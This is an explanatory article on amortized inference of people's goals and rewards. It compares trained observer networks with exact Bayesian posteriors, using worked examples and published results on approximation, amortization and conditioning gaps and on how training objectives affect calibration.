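# Amortized inference of goals and rewards: how accurate is the uncertainty?

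## How can a trained network infer what someone wants?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A helper who sees someone carry two plates to a table can conclude that the meal is for two and fetch glasses without being asked. Psychologists study this ability in people as part of theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs and desires to others. Engineers want machines to have it because people seldom tell a robot or software assistant everything they want.

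A machine can infer someone's goal with a Bayesian calculation, which weighs every possible goal against the observed behaviour and is usually slow. Alternatively, engineers can train a neural network on many examples beforehand, so that it infers the goal from new behaviour in a single pass. This is called amortized inference. The network's answer only approximates the result of the Bayesian calculation, and its uncertainty can be far too low or too high given the behaviour.

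### Bayes' rule for goals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) defines a goal, in its most basic form, as a state of the world that a person tries to bring about. A reward function is a richer description of what someone wants. It assigns a number to every state, so it can represent how much better one outcome is than another and how much effort each is worth. A goal is the special case in which every move has a small negative reward until the person reaches the goal state.

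An observer starts with a prior, the belief about the person's goal before seeing any behaviour. The observer also needs a human model, which is an assumed rule by which a goal or a reward produces actions. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the belief after seeing the behaviour:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g}P(\text{actions}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

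A goal gains probability when it makes the observed actions likely, and the denominator sums over all possible goals so that the probabilities add up to one. The exact posterior is the result of applying this rule to a stated prior and a stated human model. Only the arithmetic is exact, so the posterior can still be wrong about what the person wants if the human model misdescribes them.

The posterior over rewards rarely narrows to one answer. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a four-state example in which at least three reasonable reward functions explain the same behaviour. The person keeps returning to one state, perhaps because that state is valuable or because one of the two states it sometimes leads to is valuable. More data may not help, because several reward functions can fit equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations (Bajgar,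 Tisnikar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### The standard human model

People do not always take the best available action, so the human model has to allow for mistakes. The standard one makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $s$ is the person's situation, $a$ is an action, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks good actions. When it is zero, every action is equally likely, and when it is very high, the person almost always chooses the best one. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model. Ramachandran and Amir used it to infer rewards, and also assumed that the person follows a fixed strategy over time, so each action is a separate piece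 of evidence and the probabilities of the actions multiply.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) mentions alternatives, including a model that scores whole paths instead of single actions, one in which the person acts rationally apart from rare lapses, and models of particular kinds of irrationality. Each gives a different posterior from the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. A model with one fixed goal can explain this only as noise, that is, as a low $\beta$. A model that lets goals change can infer that she changed her mind, and one that also includes subgoals can infer that she had finished an errand.

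To test such models, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. People rated goals A and B about equally likely while the path was equally direct for both, and rated them differently once the figure passed the wall and turned. When a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B and the figure walked round the wall anyway, people rated B as less likely well before the turn. The model that allowed changes of goal predicted these ratings closely. The experiment supports the model as an account of how observers interpret behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about how people behave, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves.

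### A person heading for A or B

Suppose a person is walking to one of two places, A or B, each with prior probability 1/2. If the goal is A, each step points towards A with probability 2/3 and towards B with probability 1/3. If the goal is B, the probabilities swap. This is the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ times the difference in $Q^*$ equal to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, which makes a step towards the goal twice as likely as a step towards the other place.

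Each step towards A therefore doubles the odds in favour of A, and each step towards B halves them. After $n$ steps towards A and none towards B, the odds are $2^n$ to 1 and the exact posterior for A is $2^n/(2^n+1)$.

| Steps towards A | Odds, A to B | Exact posterior for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
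| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.97 |

Suppose an observer network, which is trained to turn a person's behaviour into predictions or beliefs about that person, sees two steps towards A and reports a probability of 0.97 for A, the belief that five steps would justify. It correctly identifies A as the likelier goal, but it is overconfident. Among people who take two such steps, one in five is going to B, while a probability of 0.97 implies about one in 33. The error also affects later beliefs. If the person now takes three steps towards B, the exact posterior for A falls to 0.33, but an observer who started from 0.97 and updated perfectly afterwards would still give A a probability of 0.80.

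The same 0.97 would be exactly right under a different human model in which people step towards their goal about 85% of the time. So we cannot tell from a single overconfident report whether the network did the inference badly or learned a different assumption about how reliable people are.

An assistant needs probabilities for a person's possible goals, not only a best guess, because they determine whether it should act now, wait for another step or ask. In *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the speed-up from a household assistant's help fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the assistant kept a single hypothesis about a simulated person's goal instead of several weighted ones.

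### Why exact inference is slow

The A-or-B example is easy because it has only two goals and the probabilities of the steps are given. Usually there are more goals, and the probabilities have to be computed. Computing the probability of an action under the Boltzmann model requires $Q^*$, which depends on the best course of action from that point on, so a computer has to solve a planning problem for each goal before it can judge whether the behaviour fits.

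The direct method is enumeration. The computer lists every possible goal, plans for each one, works out how likely the observed actions would be if the person had that goal, multiplies by the goal's prior probability, and rescales the results to sum to one. The computing time is the number of goals times the time needed to plan for each, and the number of goals grows quickly. If a person laying a table might want zero to three of each of ten kinds of object, there are more than a million possible goals. Zhang and colleagues describe the general case as intractable because the space of hypotheses can be infinite and each hypothesis needs its own forward planning.

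Some systems reduce only the computation needed for planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together while each sees the target from a different side. For each candidate target, a language model generates actions the person might take, and the robot's belief shifts towards the candidates whose actions match what the person did. This avoids computing an optimal plan for every candidate, but the system must still consider the candidates one by one.

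Rewards are harder still because they are continuous, so they can't all be listed. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples possible rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new reward. If it is more probable than the current one, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the current one's. In the A-or-B example after two steps towards A, a chain that always proposes the other goal would move from B to A every time and from A to B a quarter of the time. It would spend four-fifths of its time at A, which matches the exact posterior of 0.80. Since the method uses only ratios, it never needs the sum over all hypotheses.

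The method needs many steps because small jumps give nearly identical samples and large jumps mostly land on improbable rewards, which the algorithm rejects. In the method's original form, each step may also require fresh planning, so a computer may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times, as Bajgar and colleagues note. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this work with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which stores the best plan for the current reward and revises it only when a new reward makes it suboptimal. They also proved that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states. This is encouraging for small problems, but the proof covers only the special case of a uniform prior over suitably small rewards.

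ValueWalk, a 2024 algorithm by Bajgar and colleagues, proposes values of $Q^*$ and calculates the rewards they imply. This avoids the planning needed to compute $Q^*$ from rewards, because the reward for an action is its $Q^*$ minus the discounted value of the situation that follows.

Even with such savings, sampling has trouble with problems of many dimensions. In this field it serves mainly as a reference, because it approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough and does not require choosing the posterior's shape in advance. Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples for each of 100 small grid worlds and judged faster methods by their distance from those samples. Such a reference is available only for problems small enough to sample well, and any errors in the human model carry over to it.

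### Paying for inference in advance

Amortization is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do heavy computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014) brought the idea to psychology in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. They observed that most general inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. They proposed that people store earlier inferences and reuse them.

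In their first experiment, 146 people reasoned about a hierarchy of military officers, each more likely to defect if the officer above had defected. Among participants who answered an easy question before a harder one that contained it, answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.28. The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. A second experiment found that people also answered the harder question faster when the easy one came first. A drawback of reuse, which the first experiment relied on, is that a person's error on the easy question carries over to the harder one.

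Machine learning applies the same idea with a network in place of a memory. In *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019) describe this as a change from optimization to regression. A programmer trains one function that maps any observation directly to an approximate posterior, instead of searching for the best one separately for each case. Sharing one function among all cases loses some accuracy, which researchers call the amortization gap. The function can also output only a limited set of distributions, and researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the approximation gap.

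To train the network on the walker example, a program could draw a goal from the prior, generate some steps with the human model, and give the steps to the network. It would then adjust the network's weights so that the true goal receives more probability, and repeat this for many simulated walkers. Afterwards, the network takes in a new walker's steps and outputs a probability for A in one pass. All the planning the human model needs happens during training.

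Zhang and colleagues train their system, MindZero, without the true goals. A language model proposes several goals, each with a probability, and a planner or another language model scores how well each goal explains the person's actions. Training rewards proposals that explain the actions well and are plausible before the actions are seen, with a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. After training, the model infers goals without the planner.

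Where a system's errors appear depends partly on what it amortizes over. The ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), amortized over simulated agents. After training on many of them, it could form expectations about a new agent from a few episodes. Such a network may go wrong on a person unlike anyone in its training set. The 2026 network of Bajgar and colleagues amortizes over states. They fit it to the demonstrations of a single expert, after which it outputs a belief about the value of any action in any state. It is least reliable in states the expert never visited, and a new expert requires a new training run. Gershman and Goodman's participants amortized over questions about one fixed situation, where one bad answer can lead to errors in the related ones.

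## Why does the network's belief differ from the exact posterior?

The network's error consists of the approximation gap, which comes from its limited set of possible outputs, and the amortization gap, which comes from using one function for all cases. To measure these gaps, we need a way to quantify how far apart two beliefs are.

### Measuring the difference between two beliefs

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q$ is the network's belief and $p$ is the exact posterior, it is

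$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_g q(g)\ln\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}$$

For each goal $g$, we take the logarithm of the network's probability divided by the exact posterior probability, then average these logarithms using the network's probabilities as weights. This divergence is zero when the two beliefs agree and positive otherwise, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Swapping the two beliefs gives the reverse divergence, and a network trained on that behaves differently.

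In the walker example, the exact posterior for A after two steps is 0.80, and the network reports 0.97 (32/33 before rounding). The ratio of the network's probability to the exact one is 1.21 for A, with logarithm 0.192, and 0.15 for B, with logarithm −1.887. Weighting the logarithms by the network's probabilities, 0.97 and 0.03, gives a divergence of 0.129 nats. An underconfident network that reported 0.576 for A would have the same divergence. The divergence therefore measures the size of the error but not whether the network is overconfident or underconfident.

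### The evidence lower bound

To compute the divergence directly, we would need the exact posterior, which is the thing that is too slow to compute. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) avoids this. Let $x$ be the behaviour and let $p(x,g)$ be the prior probability of a goal times the probability of the behaviour given that goal. Bayes' rule says that $p(g\mid x)=p(x,g)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the total probability of the behaviour. Substituting this into the divergence gives

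$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(g\mid x))=\ln p(x)-\sum_g q(g)\ln\frac{p(x,g)}{q(g)}$$

The sum on the right is the ELBO. Moving it to the other side gives

$$\ln p(x)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(g\mid x))$$

Since the divergence is never negative, the ELBO is never more than the log probability of the data, which statisticians also call the evidence. In the walker example, the total probability of two steps towards A is 5/18, whose logarithm is −1.281. A report of 0.97 has an ELBO of −1.410, which is 0.129 lower. A report of 0.80 would have an ELBO equal to the log probability.

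A program can estimate the ELBO by drawing goals from the network's belief, without summing over all possible goals. While the human model stays fixed, any change to the network that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, because the total probability $p(x)$ does not depend on the network. If training also adjusts the human model, $p(x)$ changes too, and the ELBO can rise without the belief getting closer to the posterior.

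### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

A network can output only certain distributions, which make up its approximating family. Let $q^*$ be the member of the family that comes closest to the exact posterior for a given case. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total error at this point:

$$\ln p(x)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\underbrace{\ln p(x)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)-\mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

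The approximation gap is the error that would remain if the network output the best distribution its output format can express. The amortization gap is the additional error from outputting a worse one.

For the walker, a network that can output any probability for A can output the exact posterior, 0.80, so its approximation gap is zero and the whole 0.129 nats is amortization gap. A network that can only output a single goal in effect gives that goal probability 1. Its best output is A, which leaves an approximation gap of $\ln(1/0.8)=0.223$ nats.

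| Network's output after two steps towards A | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any probability allowed, reports 0.97 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| One goal only, names A | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| One goal only, names B | 0.223 | 1.386 | 1.609 |

The approximation gap of the network that names one goal shrinks as evidence for that goal accumulates, from 0.693 nats before the first step to 0.223 after two steps towards A and 0.031 after five. Such a network is furthest from the exact posterior when the behaviour gives the least evidence about the goal, which is also when an assistant has most reason to ask.

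### How large the gaps are

Researchers can compute both gaps exactly by enumeration when there are few possible goals, but they usually have to estimate them when the hidden variables are continuous.

Cremer and colleagues did this for variational autoencoders. In these models, one network, the decoder, generates an image from a hidden list of numbers (50 in these experiments). A second network, the encoder, does the amortized inference by inferring the hidden numbers from the image. In the basic version, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with a separate mean and variance for each hidden number and no correlations between them.

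After training a model, the researchers took 1,000 of its training images (100 for the hardest data set). For each image, they started the Gaussian at the prior instead of the encoder's output and adjusted its means and variances step by step until the ELBO stopped improving, which gave an estimate of $q^*$. To estimate $\ln p(x)$, they computed lower bounds with two methods and kept the higher one. On simulated images, one of these methods was accurate to within 0.1 nats for the two easier data sets and within 1 nat for the hardest. If the estimate of $\ln p(x)$ is too low, the approximation gap comes out too small, but the amortization gap does not change, because it is the difference between two ELBOs.

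| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The amortization gap made up a larger share of the total gap as the images became harder to model. A more flexible family did not remove it. On the CIFAR images, a model trained with such a family had an approximation gap of only 1.60 nats but an amortization gap of 42.12 nats.

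These numbers probably understate the approximation gap in goal inference. The decoder and encoder learn together, so the decoder can learn a model whose exact posteriors are nearly Gaussian. Cremer and colleagues found signs of this on MNIST. When they trained a model with the flexible family and then fitted the best Gaussian to each of its posteriors, the gap was 24.60 nats, compared with 1.43 for the model trained with Gaussians. A fixed human model cannot adapt in this way, so if its exact posterior over someone's rewards has two separate peaks, they remain whichever family the engineer picks.

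The measurements also date from 2018 and come from small image models, so the sizes in nats do not carry over to goals or rewards. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, still uses the concept, describing the amortization gap as the accuracy that amortized methods in general give up to answer new cases with almost no computation.

### Networks that are too small

One cause of the amortization gap is limited capacity, because the rule that turns observations into the best belief can be too complicated for a small network to represent accurately. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500, the amortization gap of the Gaussian models fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. However, the decoder learned alongside the encoder in each run, so the two encoders had to match different posteriors.

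Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained one model on MNIST, froze its decoder so that the exact posteriors could not change, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. With the Gaussian family, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was only 1.91. They then added a flow, a series of trainable, invertible transformations that can give the Gaussian a more complicated shape. The approximation gap fell to 0.43, and the amortization gap fell much further, to 12.86. The flow's extra parameters evidently compensated for some of the weak encoder's limitations. So a better result from a richer family does not show that the old family had the wrong shape.

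### Cases unlike the training cases

The numbers above all come from training images. A network can also learn its training cases well and do worse on new ones. Cremer and colleagues found that the approximation gap was about the same on held-out images as on training images, while the encoder overfitted more than the decoder.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, measured a total gap on MNIST test images of 8.54 nats for a standard encoder and 11.32 for a larger one. Enlarging the encoder had reduced the error on training cases in the earlier experiments, but here it increased the error on new cases. Shu and colleagues therefore tried to make the encoder smoother, so that similar images would get similar beliefs, by adding random noise to its input during training. This reduced the gap on MNIST to 6.34 nats. The gap also fell on a data set of silhouettes,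 from 28.90 to 23.40, but it rose slightly on OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters, from 12.03 to 12.56.

Shu and colleagues chose data sets with relatively few training examples, which makes overfitting likely. A goal-inference network that learns from a simulator is less prone to overfitting, because the simulator can generate new walkers throughout training. But more simulated walkers would not help the network with someone who takes detours that the simulator never generates.

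### Evidence that the network does not receive

A network may also lack some of the evidence that its training objective depends on. *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) studies this in models of sequences. Engineers often give the network only the observations up to the present, while the ELBO compares its belief with the posterior given the whole sequence. The network must then assign the same belief to all sequences that begin the same way.

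We might expect the best shared belief to be the average of the possible full posteriors, which is the correct belief given the beginning alone. Bayer and colleagues proved that the ELBO favours something else. If $C$ is the part that the network receives and $\bar C$ is the missing part, the optimum is

$$q(g\mid C)\propto\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar C\mid C}\,[\ln p(g\mid C,\bar C)]\big)$$

This formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so it behaves like a product of the possible posteriors. A goal that is very improbable under one of them gets a low probability overall, even if another gives it a high probability.

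The walker example shows how this produces overconfidence. After one step towards A, the exact posterior for A is 0.67. Suppose the network receives only this step, but the ELBO scores its belief against a longer walk. Each hidden step towards A adds $\ln 2$ to the log odds for A, and each step towards B subtracts $\ln 2$. Given the first step, the chance that the goal is A is 2/3, so each hidden step counts on average as $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}-\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{9}$ of a step towards A. With nine hidden steps, the best shared belief equals the exact posterior after two steps towards A, so the network learns to output 0.80. With 36 hidden steps, it learns to output 0.97.

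A bigger network or a richer family would not reduce this error, because 0.97 is the optimum for this objective. Bayer and colleagues therefore treat the error as a third gap, the conditioning gap. If we measured it case by case, as Cremer and colleagues do, we would count it as part of the amortization gap. When the person's goal is fixed, an engineer can avoid the error by scoring each belief only against the steps the network has received so far.

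Bayer and colleagues presented MNIST images to a model one row at a time. The model reached an ELBO of −98.99 per image when its inference network received only the rows so far, against −88.45 when the network received the whole image. The difference disappears when the missing part would add nothing about the hidden variable, for example because the observations so far already reveal it. The difference was also small on traffic speed data, where a network that received a few observations from the start of the day in advance did about as well on the test set as one that received the whole day (−2.75 against −2.78).

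### Averaging episodes instead of adding them

The missing information can be just the number of episodes. A network that reads several episodes of a person's behaviour has to combine them into one summary. An engineer can have it add up the episodes or average them, but averaging discards how many there were. In exact inference the evidence adds up, because each step changes the log odds by a fixed amount, so the total depends on the number of steps.

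Suppose one walker takes three steps towards A and one towards B, and another takes thirty towards A and ten towards B. The first walker's net evidence is two steps towards A, which gives A a posterior of 0.80. The second's is twenty steps, which gives odds of about a million to one. The average step is the same for both, so a network that receives only the average must output the same belief for both.

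A network that isn't given the number of steps has to use the same belief for short and long walks, and that belief will be a compromise between their exact posteriors. Suppose that, among walkers who step only towards A, the training data contain two-step and five-step walks equally often. The exact posterior probabilities that A is the goal are 0.80 and 0.97. Applying the formula from Bayer and colleagues, with the number of steps as the missing input, gives a best shared belief of 0.92. This is overconfident for people the assistant has barely observed and underconfident for people it has observed for longer. Since the network doesn't become more confident with more observation, an assistant can't use its reported uncertainty to judge whether it has watched long enough.

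Adding up the evidence from each step is correct only if the steps are independent given the goal, as the standard human model assumes. If a person walks the same way every morning out of habit, ten mornings provide much less than ten times the evidence of one, and a network that adds them up will be overconfident. A network given both the average across episodes and the number of episodes can learn how much evidence each further episode adds, if the training data contain such habits.

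### Models in which one function is not enough

For some models, an amortization gap would remain even if the network had unlimited capacity and training. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when this happens. They consider observations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with its own hidden variable $z_n$, and parameters $\theta$ shared by all the observations. In goal inference, $x_n$ could be one person's behaviour, $z_n$ that person's goal, and $\theta$ how reliably people in general act on their goals.

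Margossian and Blei compare two ways of approximating the posterior. Factorized inference fits a separate belief to each hidden variable, and amortized inference computes each belief from the corresponding observation $x_n$ with one shared function. Because a function always gives the same output for the same input, it can match the separate fits only if identical observations always call for identical beliefs. Margossian and Blei prove that, apart from special cases with convenient symmetries, this condition holds for simple hierarchical models and no others. In these models, each person's goal depends only on the shared parameters, and their behaviour depends only on that goal and the shared parameters. One person's behaviour therefore affects beliefs about another person's goal only through the shared parameters. That influence is the same for everyone, so a single function can include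 it.

The condition fails for hidden Markov models, in which each hidden variable depends on the one before. An example is a model of a person whose goal can change from step to step. Baker and colleagues needed a model of this kind to predict how people judge goals. A network that reads one step at a time gets the same input for a step towards A whether the steps around it go towards A or towards B, but the exact posterior for the person's goal at that moment differs between the two cases.

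Giving the function more input can help close the gap. Margossian and Blei tested a time series in which each hidden variable depends only on the previous observation. A network that received the current and previous observations closed the gap with 4 units per layer, while one that received only the current observation failed to close it even with 20. For some hidden Markov models, however, they proved that nothing short of the full sequence is enough. The gap closes trivially if the function receives the entire data set, so the result limits networks that read a person's history through a short window more than those that read all of it.

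The variational autoencoder is a simple hierarchical model, so its structure does not make the gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured unavoidable. On 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, Margossian and Blei's amortized method reached the same ELBO as fitting each image separately once the network's layers had 64 units. Training does not always achieve this match, though. In a smaller nonlinear example, some runs had not converged after 20,000 iterations, depending on their random starting point.

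The theorem also compares amortized inference with the best factorized belief, which may itself be far from the exact posterior, so closing the amortization gap does not remove any approximation gap. Margossian and Blei don't establish how accurate the shared function is on new data, where Shu and colleagues found the larger errors.

### Common cases and rare ones

Training minimises the average error, so a small network does best by being accurate on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, used this to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some studies (base rate neglect) and too little weight to the data in others (conservatism). They propose that the brain has a recognition model, which, like an amortized network, maps questions directly to probability distributions. Because its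 resources are limited, the model would adapt to the questions it receives most often, and the direction of its errors would depend on what those questions were like.

The walker example illustrates both errors. Suppose only one person in ten goes to A, and we see two steps towards A. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, so the exact posterior for A is 0.31. A network that learned to ignore the prior would report 0.80, and one that ignored the steps would report 0.10. Either error could come from a shortcut that works well in the right setting. If nearly all the training walks were long and decisive, the prior would rarely change the answer, and a small network would lose little by ignoring it.

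Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory in an experiment and could produce either kind of under-reaction by changing the distribution of questions that people had seen. Dasgupta's *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* adds that nine simulations and a reanalysis of earlier data agreed with the theory, including how sample size affects people's reactions to a sample. These results are about people, so they don't show how strong the effect is in any particular network. But the argument requires only limited capacity and training on the average error, and observer networks can have both.

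These errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out over many users. If an assistant's network learned mostly from people with clear and common goals, it could be consistently too sure about what people with unusual goals want, even with a low average training error.

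## Does training teach a network to be uncertain by the right amount?

Most of the errors described so far came from networks that had not learned the best belief for their training objective. A network that did learn it could still be uncertain by the wrong amount if the objective rewarded the wrong belief, as happens with the conditioning gap.

Two common training objectives are the log score, which needs examples of people with known goals, and the ELBO, which does not. The exact posterior is the optimum for both. When a network can't reach it, the log score tends to produce beliefs that are too broad, and the ELBO tends to produce beliefs that are too narrow.

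### Training on people with known goals

The training loop for simulated walkers maximises the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true goal.

Of the simulated walkers who have taken two steps towards A, four in five are going to A. A report of 0.97 for A scores −0.03 for the walkers going to A and −3.50 for the others, an average of −0.72. A report of 0.80 averages −0.50.

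No report does better than the exact posterior. Let $p(g)$ be the exact posterior for some behaviour and $q(g)$ the network's belief. Among simulated people who behave this way, goal $g$ occurs with frequency $p(g)$, so the average log score is $\sum_g p(g)\ln q(g)$. Since $\ln t\le t-1$, the loss from reporting $q$ instead of $p$ is

$$\sum_g p(g)\ln p(g)-\sum_g p(g)\ln q(g)=-\sum_g p(g)\ln\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}\;\ge\;-\sum_g p(g)\left(\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}-1\right)=0$$

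The two sides are equal only when $t=1$, that is, when $q(g)=p(g)$ for every goal.

This loss is the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which swaps the two beliefs in the ELBO's reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The reverse KL was the same for walker reports of 0.97 and 0.576, but the forward KL is 0.224 nats for the overconfident 0.97 and 0.113 for the underconfident 0.576. The log score therefore penalises this overconfidence about twice as much.

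The program never has to compute the exact posterior, because drawing a goal and then simulating behaviour gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the behaviour first and then a goal from its posterior. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the training behaviour comes from the same model that defines the posterior. If the training data were instead recordings of real people who had stated their goals, the optimal prediction would be the true frequency of each goal among people who behave that way. This would not require a model of human behaviour, but someone would have to collect the goals.

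### Training without known goals

The ELBO uses goals sampled from the network's own predicted distribution, so the program can train on recordings of real people whose goals are not labeled.

Unlike the log score, the ELBO can be used to train a network on data without known parameters, which is an advantage when people do not behave as the simulator assumes. In one test, Mittal and colleagues trained networks to fit a nonlinear regression model and tested them on data from a different kind of process. The network trained with the log score had a prediction error of 8.56, and the one trained with the ELBO on the same simulated data had an error of 0.12. Training with the ELBO on data from the new process reduced the error to 0.055. These are errors in prediction, so they do not show whether the networks were suitably unsure about the parameters.

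The ELBO's drawback is that the reverse KL weights each error by the network's own probabilities. If the network gives a plausible goal no probability, that goal adds nothing to the sum. If it gives some probability to a goal that the evidence has nearly ruled out, the large ratio $q(g)/p(g)$ produces a large penalty. The forward KL has the opposite bias, since it weights errors by the exact posterior and becomes infinite if the network rules out a possible goal.

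### A posterior with two peaks

Suppose a shopper picks up a mid-priced bottle of wine and puts it back. They may want a cheaper bottle or a more expensive one. On a price scale where the rejected bottle is at 0, suppose the exact posterior for the price they want has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A network that can output only one Gaussian must cover either one peak or both.

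| Network's belief | Forward KL (log score) | Reverse KL (ELBO) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper peak only: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |
| Both peaks: mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Training with the log score produces the wide Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance as the exact posterior. Its best guess is the price the shopper has just rejected, and it gives a 25% probability to prices within 1 of that, compared with 2% under the exact posterior, but its width does show that the estimate is uncertain. Training with the ELBO produces a belief very close to one of the peaks. If that is the upper peak, the network gives about a 0.1% chance that the shopper wants something cheaper, when the correct figure is 50%, and an assistant relying on it would have no reason to ask the shopper.

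Mittal and colleagues tested this effect on data from two clusters, where the network had to infer the two cluster centres. Nothing in the data determines which centre comes first, so the exact posterior has a peak for each ordering. The researchers drew samples from each network's belief and measured their distance from MCMC samples, using the squared Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of samples has to move to match the other. Samples from the prior were 4.01 away. For networks with a transformer architecture, the distances were:

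| What the network can output | Trained with the log score | Trained with the ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 2.40 | 2.98 |
| A flow | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Using a flow halved the distance when the network was trained with the log score but did not reduce it when the network was trained with the ELBO. Samples from the ELBO network had only one ordering of the clusters. The same kind of flow got much closer when trained with the log score, so the approximating family cannot fully explain the ELBO network's results.

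The ELBO network nevertheless predicted the data better, with an error of 0.47 against 0.62. A single ordering of the clusters is enough to predict where the points lie, so ignoring the other ordering did not make the network's predictions worse.

The comparison differed in problems with many dimensions. On linear regression with 100 inputs, the ELBO network was closer to the reference (4.90, against 5.64 for the log-score network). On nonlinear regression with 25 inputs, neither network was much closer than the prior (36.0 for the ELBO and 36.3 for the log score, against 36.5 for the prior). Mittal and colleagues call the measure a crude proxy because the MCMC samples are themselves approximate.

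### Learning to predict what comes next

Many observer networks learn to predict what a person will do next, without ever outputting a belief about goals. They train on many short episodes, each with a different hidden goal or setting. Training a network with a memory this way is a form of meta-learning, because the network has to learn how to use the observations so far to learn about each new episode.

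The log score argument applies here too, with the next observation in place of the goal. The best forecast is the true probability of the next observation given the earlier ones. A Bayesian would calculate it by averaging the forecasts under each possible goal, weighted by the goals' posterior probabilities. For a walker who has taken two steps towards A, the probability that the next step is also towards A is $0.80\times\frac23+0.20\times\frac13=0.60$. A network that reaches the best possible score must give the same forecasts as a Bayesian, even though no one has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

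Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks simple enough to have known optimal solutions. In ten of them, a network predicted the next value in a random sequence, such as flips of a coin whose bias changed from episode to episode. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and must balance trying both against using the one that seems better. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, for each task.

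The researchers compared each network with an exact Bayesian agent on 500 episodes. For the prediction tasks, they added up the KL divergence between the two agents' forecasts over each episode, and for the bandits they compared the rewards. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents. In the examples they plotted, this held for 30 steps, although the networks had trained on only 20.

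Mikulik and colleagues also examined what the networks stored. For a coin, a Bayesian needs only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the LSTM's memory into these counts, and forecasts calculated from the translated counts closely matched the LSTM's own. Translating the counts back into the LSTM's memory worked less well, probably because the LSTM also stored irrelevant details such as the order of the flips. The translation is weaker evidence than the forecasts, because in many tasks an untrained network's memory was about as easy to translate. An untrained network of this kind tends to give every sequence its own memory state, so the counts can be recovered even if the network doesn't use them.

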